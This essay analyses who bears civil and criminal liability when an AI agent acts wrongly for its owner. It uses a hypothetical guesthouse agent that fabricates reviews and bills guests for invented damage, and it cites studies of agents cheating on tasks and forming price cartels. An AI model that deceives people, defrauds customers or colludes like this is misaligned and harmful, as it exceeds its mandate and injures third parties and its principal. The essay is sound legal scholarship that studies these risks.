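| How to prove it | Evidence of what this person believed | A court can infer it from facts that would make a reasonable person investigate |
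| What they must do | Take deliberate action to avoid learning the fact | Ratify the act without investigating |
| Honest belief that nothing is wrong | Defeats the claim | May not help if a reasonable person would have checked |
| Legal effect | Counts as knowledge of the fact | Binds them to the act despite the missing facts |

Suppose the owner sincerely believes the complaint is a jealous competitor's trick. Even if this belief is unreasonable, the owner is not willfully blind, because they don't think the accusation is probably true. But they may still be willfully ignorant, since a reasonable person would have spent a few minutes checking.

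Agency law can use the looser test because it mainly allocates risk. The principal who approves the chandelier without inspecting it has done nothing seriously wrong, but it is fair that they pay for the rewiring. The reasoning fits torts less well, because the owner could be held liable as though they had deliberately lied, which is considerably more serious than having to pay for repairs.

### Is not looking as bad as knowing?

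The traditional reason for treating willful blindness as knowledge is that the two are equally culpable. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, challenged this in his *Global-Tech* dissent. He asked whether a defense lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand is as bad as one who knowingly helps the client lie. He thought the answer was not obvious and might depend on the lawyer's reasons for not finding out.

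Douglas Husak and Craig Callender had made a related objection in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994). They argued that a willfully ignorant person lacks knowledge, so convicting them under a statute that requires knowledge conflicts with the principle of legality, which lets courts punish only what the law has prohibited. Even if willfully ignorant people are as blameworthy as those who know, it is the legislature's job to say so. This argument is strong for criminal statutes but has less force in agency law, where judges developed the knowledge requirement themselves and can decide what satisfies it.

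David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox has already decided to do wrong and avoids the facts to have an excuse later. An ostrich avoids them because knowing would force a painful choice. Luban thinks an ostrich's blame depends on what they would have done had they known. A guesthouse owner who would have left the reviews up anyway is about as bad as one who read them and left them up, while an owner who would have deleted them is less bad.

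In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, perhaps a third of the participants would have behaved well if fully informed, but took an extra dollar when they could avoid knowing whether it hurt someone else. If guesthouse owners are similar, many who avoid the log would have acted well had they read it, and treating them as if they knew would overstate their guilt. A court would also have great difficulty identifying these owners, since every owner who gets caught will claim that they would have deleted the reviews.

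Alexander Sarch's refinement in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) avoids some of this difficulty. Sarch argues that people have a duty to inform themselves before doing something that might be harmful, and that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge only when the breach of that duty is serious enough. The seriousness of the breach depends on factors such as how easily the person could have checked, how much harm was at stake and why they didn't look. All three count against the owner in week three. The check would take minutes, the rival is losing money every day, and the most likely reasons for not looking are profit and embarrassment. An owner who avoided a log because it contained guests' private messages would have a better excuse, though they could still have searched it for the rival's name.

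Equal culpability may be the wrong question in a civil case, because the rival loses the same $30,000 whether the owner is a fox or an ostrich. The practical reason for treating blindness as knowledge is also stronger in civil cases. Otherwise owners would do better by not looking, and those with the most to hide would gain the most. Differences in blame can still affect any punishment added to compensation.

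### Disclosures that nobody read

Most people who leave a log unread do so because they are busy or the log is long and dull, not because they are avoiding something. The US Supreme Court dealt with this ordinary ignorance in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020).

Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012 and had money in two of its retirement plans. The plans' managers had put much of it into hedge funds and other investments with high fees. In 2015 he sued them for managing the plans imprudently. Federal law gave him six years to sue, or three years from when he had "actual knowledge" of the breach. Intel had emailed him that notices describing the investments were on a website, and its records showed he had visited the site repeatedly. He testified that he did not remember reviewing the notices and had not known about the hedge funds.

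The Court decided unanimously that people do not necessarily have actual knowledge of what is in a disclosure they received but never read, or cannot recall reading. Actual knowledge requires that they in fact became aware of the information. Congress could have started the time limit for suing when a diligent person would have found out, as it had done elsewhere in the same statute. The Court accepted that its decision might weaken the protection for plan managers, but left that for Congress to fix.

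The Sulyma decision interprets one phrase in one statute, so it doesn't control a state-law claim against a guesthouse. If courts reason the same way, though, an owner does not know about the reviews just because the agent recorded them. It seems fairer to expect an owner to check a log of work done for them than to expect Sulyma to read what his employer sent him about its own decisions. But that is a reason to find constructive knowledge, since it concerns what the owner ought to have read.

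The Court also explained how to prove that someone did know. Witnesses must answer truthfully under oath about what they remember reading. Electronic records can show whether a person viewed a document, and later conduct can show that they acted on it. In her *Opinion analysis*, Shnitser calls this a roadmap for plan managers, who can use data on how people interact with electronic disclosures. The same kind of data could seriously undermine a denial by the guesthouse owner, for example if they say they never opened the log but the software recorded them scrolling through it for ten minutes on the day of the complaint.

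*Sulyma and Its Aftermath* (2022) describes the Court as holding that willful blindness can also start the three-year clock, but the Court said only that defendants may still argue that willful blindness supports a finding of actual knowledge. Intel had not argued this.

### A message about discounts

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a 2016 competition case (EU Law Radar, *Case C-74/14, Eturas*). Eturas ran a booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used on their websites. At 12:20 pm on August 27, 2009, its administrator told at least two of them, through the system's internal mailbox, that from 2:00 pm the system would automatically reduce any online discount above 3% to 3%. Agencies could still give customers more, but only by taking extra technical steps. The message took the form of a change to the platform's terms and conditions (Kluwer Competition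 Law Blog, 2017), which people often don't read.

Competitors may not agree to limit discounts. Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had done so, reasoning that agencies that did not object to a message about the limit had tacitly agreed to it. Some agencies said they had never received or read the message, because Eturas's system accounted for very little of their business.

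The Court of Justice treated knowing about the message and agreeing to it as separate questions. It held that, under the presumption of innocence, a court cannot conclude that the agencies ought to have been aware of the message's contents merely because it was sent. A court may presume that they were aware if other objective and consistent evidence supports this, but it must give them a realistic chance to rebut the presumption. An agency could do so by showing that it did not receive the message, did not look at that part of the system, or did not look until later.

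If an agency knew about the message, a court could presume that it had joined the scheme. The Court of Justice explained that silent approval encourages an infringement to continue and makes it harder to discover. An agency could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap or reporting it to the authorities. Since the agencies could not tell who else had received the message, a clear objection to the administrator might also be enough. Evidence that the agency had systematically given discounts above 3% might be enough too. If an agency did not know about the message, the cap in the software was not enough to show that it had agreed.

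The court's reasoning fits the guesthouse case well. A notification in the agent's dashboard saying "40 reviews posted" would not by itself prove that the owner knew about them. If the owner later changed the guesthouse's own listing to mention its "many recent reviews", that would be the kind of additional evidence the court wanted. Once the owner knows, distancing means objecting clearly to someone relevant or acting inconsistently with accepting the scheme. Replying to the rival would be an objection, and deleting the reviews would be inconsistent conduct, like giving discounts above the cap.

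The analogy has limits. The presumption of innocence applied because the agencies faced fines, whereas the rival in a civil suit has to prove only that the owner probably knew. The agencies were also accused of agreeing with competitors, who in that setting can take silence as a sign that they can safely charge more, while the guesthouse owner's rival can conclude only that nobody is answering.

### The contractor who worked for everyone

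*VM Remonts*, another 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice, concerned a company that did not know what its contractor was doing. A subcontractor called MMD lietas helped PK, a Latvian food supplier, prepare a bid to supply kindergartens. MMD lietas also used PK's bid as a reference for the bids it was preparing for two of PK's competitors. Wathelet (2015), in *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet*, advised the court on the basis that PK did not know this.

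As the law firm Steptoe explains, the court distinguished employees from outside service providers. A company is liable for its employees' anticompetitive acts whether or not it knew about them. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2016), it is liable for an independent provider's acts if the provider was in fact working under its direction or control, if it knew what the provider and the competitors were aiming at and intended to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen their conduct and "was prepared to accept the risk". Pinsent Masons notes that the court left it to the Latvian judges to apply this to PK.

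Liability for a foreseeable risk is the most interesting of these for AI agents. It is close to recklessness but a little easier to prove, because the company need not have foreseen the collusion if it reasonably could have. It is unclear how anyone would prove that a company accepted a risk it never thought about. Sanchez-Graells, a law professor, found this part of the test less satisfactory than the rest of the judgment.

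Suppose the guesthouse's agent had agreed room prices with a rival's agent instead of posting reviews. A European court might not need to ask what the owner could have foreseen, because software running on the owner's instructions is probably under their direction or control. The owner would have a better argument if the agent were a hosted service that handled pricing for several guesthouses and took few instructions from any of them. What the owner could have foreseen would then matter a great deal. An owner who had read that agents formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations, and let one set prices unsupervised, would find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen a price agreement.

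### What the agent knew

So far the question has been what the owner personally knew, but the law often treats a human agent's knowledge as the principal's. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement* applies this rule to facts that are material to the agent's duties. Otherwise a business could avoid knowledge by leaving matters to its staff. The rule has an exception for an agent who acts against the principal and solely for someone else's purposes. Even then, section 5.04 charges the principal with the agent's knowledge if the principal ratified the act or knowingly kept a benefit from it.

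The shortcut generally does not help to prove ratification. If it did, it would be very useful to the rival in a case where a desk clerk had written the reviews, because the clerk knew they were false and the owner would be treated as knowing that too. But an agent nearly always knows what it has done, so if its knowledge counted as the principal's, the requirement that principals know what they are ratifying would mean very little.

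Applying imputation to software is harder. Kleinberger calls "electronic agent", a statutory term, "oxymoronic" in agency law, and if a program cannot be an agent, section 5.03 does not cover what it knows. The law imputes a clerk's knowledge partly because the clerk has a duty to pass on important facts. Software has no such duty, though a developer can design it to report them. It is also unclear what a software agent "knows". The guesthouse agent's log might show it inventing a guest called Martin, his two-night stay and his bedbug bites. A court could reasonably treat that as information that the review was false without deciding whether the model understood anything.

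Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew the other traders were mistaken about the price. Since no human at B2C2 was watching, the majority looked at what the program's author knew and believed from the time of writing it until the trades. That worked because the program was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input. It would work badly for the guesthouse, where the owner wrote two words and nobody wrote a rule about reviews.

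Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. This approach suits AI agents better because the court would not have to decide what software knows. An honest owner who saw the agent invent Martin would have realized at once that the review was false. But the court would be holding the owner to what they would have known if they had looked. That is constructive knowledge, which should not be enough for a claim that requires actual knowledge.

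### Four guesthouse owners

The standards are easier to compare when applied to owners who behave differently.

One owner never opens the log. Before the complaint, they have at most constructive knowledge, and perhaps not even that, since a reasonable person running a small guesthouse might not read a thousand lines of routine entries. After the complaint, a court could easily find willful ignorance. Willful blindness is less certain, because the owner may not think a competitor's bare accusation is probably true. If the rival sends screenshots of 40 similar reviews, all posted since the owner started using the agent, most people would find the accusation hard to doubt. The rival might also be able to prove recklessness. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a libel case against a newspaper, the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not enough by itself, but that purposely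 avoiding the truth can be.

An owner who turns off the log acts deliberately, which meets a part of the *Global-Tech* test that leaving the log unread may not. But the owner must also have thought it highly probable that there was something to find. Someone who disables logging on the first day to save money is like Kennedy's child with the wrapped package. Someone who does so an hour after the complaint is much closer to Pentalpha, and will struggle to give an innocent explanation. The hardest case is an owner who turns it off on the first day because they would rather not know what the agent does. *Global-Tech* probably doesn't cover them at that point, because they don't yet suspect anything, but their motive would count heavily against them once a complaint arrived.

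The third owner reads in a weekly summary that the agent "improved our online reputation" and that bookings are up 18%. This owner has made some effort and honestly believes that all is well, so is not willfully blind. That changes if the summary mentions that the agent "added 40 guest reviews". The agent was never a guest, so a reasonable owner would ask where the reviews came from. Many of the reports that Lee and colleagues collected were of this kind. It would also look bad for the owner to have asked the agent to leave out the details. Pentalpha similarly got a reassuring letter from its lawyer because it had not told him what he needed to know.

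The fourth owner knows from reading the research that agents like theirs often cheat, but has no specific reason to suspect that theirs has cheated.

### Knowing that agents often cheat

Courts have sometimes let general facts prove what a particular person knew. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), which the *Jewell* majority relied on, the Supreme Court let a jury infer that a heroin dealer knew his heroin was smuggled, because practically all heroin in the country was. It rejected the same inference for cocaine because companies lawfully produced a good deal of it in the United States. General facts can therefore be enough to prove knowledge if they hold in close to 100% of cases.

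No published cheating rate for AI agents is that high for the act in question. The 62.8% rate for the worst model in Gray Swan's test covers every kind of cheating, but the rival has to show that the owner believed this agent had probably posted false reviews, or at least had done something similar to a competitor. If an agent cheats on 30% of jobs and one cheat in ten harms a competitor, the chance that any given job harmed a competitor is 3%, which is not a high probability.

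If the owner gives the same agent 100 jobs and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one job harmed a competitor is about 95%. The owner can then be almost sure that the agent has wronged somebody without knowing whom, when or how. It would be strange to say that the owner therefore knows about the 40 reviews. In *Kristensen*, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat commonplace marketing as a red flag, which also suggests that a court would want something more specific.

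General knowledge becomes much more important when the complaint arrives. In an invented example, half of wronged competitors complain, while only one in 200 of the others makes a false accusation. An owner who starts out thinking there is a 3% chance that the agent has harmed this rival should raise that to about 75% after a complaint. An owner who starts at 0.1%, because they think such behavior is almost unheard of, should reach only about 9%. Few owners would do the arithmetic, but it shows why two owners can receive the same complaint and only the better-informed one will think it is probably true.

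This gives users an incentive not to read about AI agents, because what they learn makes it harder to claim later that they did not believe a complaint. The objective part of agency law's test reduces the problem, since it depends on what facts the owner had and whether a reasonable person would have investigated. A complaint that identifies specific reviews should be enough to prompt a reasonable person to investigate, even if the owner has never heard of an agent cheating.

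The fourth owner may also have been reckless earlier. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a risk can be substantial even when harm is far from highly likely. Someone who knows their agent cheats on half its tests, but still gives it the password to a review site and never checks its work, is taking such a risk from the first day. They don't know about the 40 reviews, but a claim for which recklessness is enough may not require that knowledge.

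## Why approving a crime afterwards is usually not committing it

In the early 1900s, Kentucky tobacco farmers could pool their crops for an agent to sell together. A farmer who sold pooled tobacco without the agent's written consent faced a fine of up to $250. Cook, the defendant in *Cook v. Commonwealth* (Court of Appeals of Kentucky, 1911), had pooled his half of a crop. His landlord, Martin, owned the other half and had lent him more than $200. While Cook was away, Martin hauled off the whole crop and sold it for $400. Cook agreed to the sale when he heard about it. The trial judge told the jury to convict Cook if he had ratified the sale, and the jury fined him $190.

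The appeals court reversed the conviction. Ratifying the sale would have bound Cook to it, but could not make Martin's act Cook's crime. The judges objected that the conviction punished Cook "for not complaining of what Martin had done".

The principle behind this is concurrence, which requires a guilty mind to accompany the guilty act. A treatise section on *Temporal Concurrence* gives the example of someone who plans a killing, drops the plan and later kills the intended victim by accident on a hunting trip. This person is not guilty of homicide because they no longer intended to kill when they did the act.

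The same applies if the guilty mind comes later. In the Texas case *Buckley v. State*, several men went to a house to whip a man, and one of them shot a woman there on his own impulse while the defendant was outside. Prosecutors argued that the defendant was guilty of the killing if he had ratified it afterwards, but the judge called ratification of crime "an unheard of principle in criminal law". The closest offences in Texas law were receiving stolen property and being an accessory after the fact, which are separate crimes that people commit by what they do after the original crime.

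Civil law can treat ratification as if the approval had been given before the act, because civil cases are mostly about who should bear a loss. If a criminal court did the same, it would be punishing someone for an act they had no guilty part in when it happened.

### Before the owner finds out

False reviews are more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a prosecution, so suppose instead that the guesthouse owner tells the agent to "increase revenue". The agent emails 30 former guests photographs doctored to show damage to their rooms, and bills each guest $400. They all pay, and the owner gains $12,000 but looks only at the revenue chart.

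Wire fraud, the obvious federal charge, requires an intent to defraud. The owner has none at this point, and prosecutors can't charge the agent.

Criminal law can sometimes hold a person responsible for a crime they commit through somebody blameless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates this innocent-agent doctrine with an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and innocently gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife was not. US federal law similarly treats anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) calls an AI system "the quintessential innocent agent" because it can act but cannot have a guilty mind.

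The doctrine works well against a user who tells an agent to defraud guests, but it doesn't work against this owner. Saunders already meant to kill when he handed over the apple, but the owner wanted only more revenue. Accomplice liability has the same limit. A Tennessee ruling in Open Casebook's *Group Criminality* requires an accomplice to know that an offense "is to be committed" and to share the criminal intent.

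An owner who suspected the agent might cheat is in a worse position, but suspicion is still not intent. Krook cites a 1985 case for the rule that someone who joins in one crime is also guilty of a further crime they foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence of intent.

Recklessness is enough for some crimes, mostly those involving physical harm. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* discusses Marjorie Knoller, a California dog owner who ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents before her two dogs killed a neighbor. A jury convicted her of crimes including involuntary manslaughter. A user who kept running an agent that had already endangered people could face a similar charge. Fraud generally requires more than carelessness about what one's software might do.

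### After the owner finds out

Suppose a guest complains, and this time the owner reads the log. If the owner leaves the agent running and it bills five more guests, the owner now has a guilty mind during the new frauds.

The owner might argue that they did nothing, since criminal law rarely punishes omissions. The House of Lords dealt with a similar argument in *R v Miller* (1983). Miller fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smoldering, and moved to another room. The judges upheld his arson conviction because he had started the fire, though by accident, and did nothing about it once he knew. The owner also created the danger, and switching off an agent is easier than putting out a fire. American courts are less consistent about whether people have a duty to deal with dangers they created, but prosecutors could also point to things the owner did, such as renewing the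 agent's subscription.

The owner's best precedent may be the failed prosecution of FedEx. According to Just Security, the Justice Department accused the company of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. By contrast, a jury convicted three officers of the classified-ads site Backpage, whose staff had edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. Just Security concludes that knowing about a crime and being indifferent to it generally does not make someone an accomplice.

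The owner could therefore argue that they kept the agent running for its legitimate work, much as FedEx carried parcels for everyone. I doubt many juries would accept this.

FedEx earned its ordinary shipping fee, while the owner receives everything the guests pay and could have stopped the agent's billing without losing any bookings.

Suppose ten other guests have received false bills but not yet paid. The agent has finished lying to them, but they are still deceived. In *DPP v Ray*, another House of Lords case, a student ordered a restaurant meal meaning to pay, changed his mind after eating, and sat at the table until the waiter left the room. A majority held that by staying in his seat he continued to present himself as an honest customer. An owner who knowingly lets the ten guests pay is in a similar position, although Ray, unlike the owner, had made the original representation himself.

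If the owner tries to keep the $400 by emailing the guest who complained and saying the damage was real, the owner commits a separate fraud under England's Fraud Act 2006. The Act's definition of "gain" includes keeping what one already has.

### Keeping, moving and hiding the money

Prosecutors might consider charging an owner who keeps the $12,000 with receiving stolen property or money laundering, but both charges depend on an earlier crime. One federal statute, for instance, makes it a crime to knowingly move more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds through a bank. An owner who reads the log and then transfers the $12,000 to a savings account seems to have done that. Their lawyer could answer that the agent cannot commit fraud and the owner did not intend any, so the money is not criminal proceeds. Prosecutors could argue that the scheme became criminal when the owner knowingly let it continue,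 but that argument clearly covers only payments made after that point.

English law addresses this more directly, because under the Theft Act 1968 someone who came by property innocently can steal it later by "keeping or dealing with it as owner". In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 1983)*, a police officer's employer had overpaid her by about £74 through a bank transfer. The Court of Appeal held that keeping the money could be theft if she was dishonest, even though she had not caused the mistake. The rule applies only if the recipient is legally obliged to return the money, and guests who paid for imaginary damage could probably establish that obligation.

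The Model Penal Code has a narrower rule for people who keep property they know was delivered by mistake. It applies only if the mistake was about what the property was, how much there was, or who was receiving it. The guests knew all of that but were wrong about why they owed the money, so the rule would not cover their payments.

Hiding the evidence is a more straightforward crime because it does not depend on whether anyone committed fraud. Destroying a record to impede a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not started. An owner with no criminal responsibility for the first 30 bills could therefore commit a felony by deleting the log. Prosecutors bring such charges separately. Law360's *Axiom Ince's Ex-CFO Denies Destroying Docs In SFO Probe* reports that a law firm's former finance chief denies one such charge. The firm collapsed with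 more than £60 million missing from its client accounts.

The charge of being an accessory after the fact fits the user's conduct poorly. Lumen Learning, a free textbook publisher, defines an accessory as someone who helps a party to a crime escape or avoid arrest, prosecution or conviction. Nobody can arrest the agent, so moving it to another server does not help an offender escape. The charge could apply if a guilty human was also involved, such as a freelancer the agent hired to doctor the photographs, who knew what they were for.

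### Krook's count of who is liable

Agents can already hire people through online labor platforms, and Krook worries that they will use these platforms to organize crimes in which no worker knows the plan. Krook examines whether each participant in five scenarios would be criminally liable, mainly under English law.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime unasked | No | No | No | Depends |
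| The user asks for a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| Agents direct other agents | Depends | No | Very unlikely | Depends |

"Depends" means that what the person knew or intended determines whether they are liable. Across the 20 outcomes, Krook counts one participant as clearly liable, ten as liable if they had the necessary knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine as not liable. The individual entries are one yes, eight noes, eight conditional answers and three that rate liability as unlikely to some degree. These match Krook's totals only if the two developers rated "unlikely" count as conditional and the one rated "very unlikely" counts as not liable.

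The count also makes the problem look bigger than it is. Five of the "no" answers are for the AI agent itself, which is never liable under current law. Another is for the unidentified user, who escapes because the police cannot find them or prove what they intended. The other two are for the user and the developer when an agent commits a crime unasked.

In that scenario, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and is shocked to find out that it set up a pyramid scheme. Krook does not consider a user who finds out and keeps the money. For that user, the answer should often depend on what they do next.

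Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge, and making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. Courts could infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian courts do. Like Kolt, Krook sees little point in punishing the agents themselves.

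The proposed rule for users is modelled on England's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable without fault. But the Act makes keepers pay for damage and does not make them criminals, so it supports civil liability better than criminal liability. Krook concedes that such a rule would probably still depend on foreseeability, and so might not cover a user whose agent had never misbehaved before.

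### When the user is a company

In the US, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of their job if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. The company doesn't have to make any money from the crime, as Mukherjee and Chang explain. If the guesthouse were a company and a desk clerk had sent the false bills to raise its revenue, the company could be guilty even if the owner knew nothing about them.

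The rule, which requires an employee with a guilty mind, doesn't work when software does the same thing. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, gives the example of a struggling hospital that uses an agent to bill the government and instructs it to maximize receipts without breaking the law. The agent determines that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts assigning inflated billing codes. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", but no employee has done so, and the staff were at worst negligent.

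Courts sometimes combine what different employees know, so that a company cannot escape liability by dividing the facts among its staff. But this establishes only the company's knowledge, not its intent, and it is hard to say that employees knew information none of them had read.

Prosecutors may charge whichever person was closest to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A company that assigns a junior employee to watch its agents could expose that employee to more criminal risk than the company itself faces.

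If a billing manager notices the inflated codes and submits the next month's claims anyway to keep the hospital open, an employee now has the necessary intent, and the hospital can be guilty of fraud for those claims. This gives companies a reason to prefer that nobody checks, though the willful-blindness doctrine limits how far ignorance will protect them.

### The UK offense of failing to prevent fraud

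The UK has made it easier to convict large companies. Its offense of failure to prevent fraud came into force on September 1, 2025, according to Ashfords' *How does the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 apply*. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains that an organization is guilty if a person associated with it commits one of the listed frauds intending to benefit it. The offense covers only organizations that meet two of three tests: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The guesthouse is far too small to be covered, but a hotel chain might be.

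Prosecutors don't have to show that senior managers knew about or even suspected the fraud. The organization has a defense if it can prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud (Slaughter and May, *Countdown to Compliance*). The offense applies only to organizations. It doesn't make directors personally liable for failing to prevent a fraud, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK government publishes guidance on failure to prevent fraud offence* (2024).

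An AI agent is probably not an "associated person", a category that includes employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organization. The statute refers to a "person" associated with the organization, as in *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, Section 205* (2023), and software is not a legal person.

Adding software to the list would not be enough, because prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the associated person committed the underlying fraud. Fraud requires dishonesty, so a court would have to decide whether software can be dishonest. The developer might count as an associated person if it performs services for the hotel chain, but the developer did not intend to cheat the guests either.

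WilmerHale's own example depends on a human's dishonesty. An AI system drafts an announcement that a company has won a profitable contract. The finance director knows that nobody has signed the contract yet, but approves the announcement to raise the share price, expecting to blame the software if anyone complains. That dishonesty could make the company liable, and the AI's role in starting the error would be largely irrelevant.

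A hotel chain whose agent sent false damage bills would similarly be safe from this charge until a human dishonestly took part. That could happen quite easily, because fraud by false representation covers someone who knows that a statement "might be" untrue. A manager who knows that AI systems make things up, but approves a batch of bills without checking them, may be at risk. Teaching staff that AI systems do this helps the company show that it had reasonable procedures, but makes it harder for the manager to claim that they trusted the software.

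### Is the gap worse than the cure?

*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) warns of a "liability gap" as agents become more autonomous and crimes become harder to trace to a human. Krook argues that the gap is unjust to victims and removes the deterrent. The worry is reasonable, because a business could run a hundred agents with vague, profitable goals and have no criminal responsibility for frauds it did not know about.

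But filling the gap with strict criminal liability would mean convicting people who did nothing blameworthy. The Mondaq article cites a 1983 Georgia decision against punishing people for acts they did not commit, direct, assist or know about, and a 1999 federal appeals decision that requires "some form of personal blameworthiness". However, executives responsible for food and drug safety can be guilty of misdemeanors without knowing of the violation, and an Iowa court would allow vicarious criminal liability for negligent conduct if the penalty was slight and carried no damaging stigma. These exceptions might justify a small fine for a careless user, but not a fraud conviction.

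The case against punishment is stronger for the period before discovery. The guests need their money back, and a civil court can order that without calling the owner a criminal. Some civil statutes double or triple the damages, which also helps deter such conduct. But few people will sue over $400, so a government agency may have to bring the case for all 30 guests.

The objection is much weaker once the owner has read the log, because anything they do next is their own choice. Existing crimes cover an owner who lets the agent continue, lies to guests or destroys the log. In the US, they may not cover an owner who learns of the fraud after the last payment, switches the agent off and quietly keeps the $12,000.

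A legislature could make it a crime to knowingly keep money that software obtained through conduct that would be fraud if a person did it deliberately. The software's owner would be guilty only of dishonestly choosing to keep the money, which English theft law may already punish.

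## What keeping the gain adds by itself

When an owner reads the log and quietly keeps the $12,000, it is hard to tell how much the money matters apart from the knowledge. Suppose instead that the guesthouse owner goes into hospital the day after starting the booking agent and hears nothing about work for two months. The agent posts its 40 false reviews, the rival complains to an inbox that nobody reads, and the $12,000 arrives in the owner's account.

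The money could count against this owner in three ways. A court might treat keeping it as evidence that the owner approved of the reviews. It might treat the profit as a reason to make the owner pay for the rival's losses, whether or not the owner approved. Or it might order the owner to give the money back without blaming them for anything.

Keeping a benefit ratifies an act only if the principal knows the material facts, so here it is not evidence of approval. The other two uses of the money don't depend on approval.

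### Supervision plus profit

American copyright law has a well-developed rule of vicarious liability, which makes a defendant responsible for another person's infringement if the defendant profits directly from it and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the defendant need not know about the specific infringement.

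In a dispute between record companies and the internet provider Cox, the Fourth Circuit (2024) described the main cases. In the best known, from 1963, a department store let another business run its record counter, which sold bootlegs. The store was liable because it could supervise the counter and took a percentage of every sale. The judges in that case said that a landlord who charges a fixed rent and doesn't supervise the tenant isn't liable for the tenant's infringement, but a dance-hall owner who hires a band can be, because the songs bring in customers. The operator of a swap meet could also be liable for its vendors' pirated records, even though it took no commission on them, because the records attracted customers who paid for admission, parking and refreshments.

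Suppose the guesthouse's agent had copied the rival's photographs into the owner's listing. A seller of nutritional supplements was liable when its distributors used copied photographs in advertisements, because it could control the distributors and stood to gain from the extra sales. The owner would be in a similar position. Not knowing about the copying would be no defense, though a court might doubt that an owner in a hospital bed had any practical ability to supervise the agent.

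The rule still fits AI agents poorly because it makes one person liable for another's infringement, and software is not a person. A court could instead call the owner the direct infringer, but then it wouldn't need to ask about profit. The rule also doesn't cover the reviews, which are false rather than copied. Courts have been more cautious about similar liability in trademark law. In *Hard Rock Cafe v. Concession Services* (1992), the Seventh Circuit required something like a partnership, authority to bind one another, or joint control over the infringing product.

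### What *Cox v. Sony* decided

The record companies had sued Cox over music that its subscribers shared illegally. In about two years, their contractor sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable use rules and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. In one internal message, someone at Cox recommended giving a customer another chance, although he would probably infringe again, and noted that he paid $317.63 a month. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

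Cox had plenty of warning and earned plenty of money from the subscribers responsible, but the Fourth Circuit held that it was not vicariously liable because the money did not come from the infringement. Subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online, so Cox would have earned the same if they had all stopped infringing. The record companies had no evidence that anyone chose Cox, or paid it more, in order to infringe.

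The guesthouse owner's gain passes this test more easily, because the reviews brought in the extra guests. Under the same test, a developer that charges the owner a flat $50 a month is in much the same position as Cox, while one that takes a commission on each booking is closer to the department store.

*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (Supreme Court of the United States, 2026) did not change the benefit test. According to SCOTUSblog's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Inc*, Sony had asked the Court whether a defendant met the test by expecting commercial gain from the enterprise in which the infringement occurred, or whether the gain had to come from the infringement itself. Cox Communications (2024) replied that the appeals courts did not disagree on the point. The Court turned down Sony's petition in June 2025, which does not mean that it agreed with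 the Fourth Circuit.

The Court did decide Cox's own appeal, in March 2026, about contributory infringement, which depends on intent. Cox won that too. A company that provides a service to the public is liable on this ground only if it encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will use the service to infringe is not enough.

In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) thinks the opinion may still help defendants in vicarious liability cases. The Court said it was "loath to expand" liability for other people's infringement beyond its precedents. But a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* warned that sites hosting other people's content remain at risk, since it may be easier to show that infringing material attracts their users.

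### Taking the benefits and the costs

In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley makes a more general argument for connecting liability to benefit. Dalley treats agency as a technology that lets people do more than they could alone. Without agency law, the consequences of an agent's acts would mostly fall on the agent, but the law moves them to the principal, as if the principal had acted in person. Principals must therefore bear the foreseeable costs of choosing to use an agent, and in return they are entitled to what the agent earns for them. Dalley's moral premise is that nobody can "justly retain the benefits of her actions while refusing to pay the costs."

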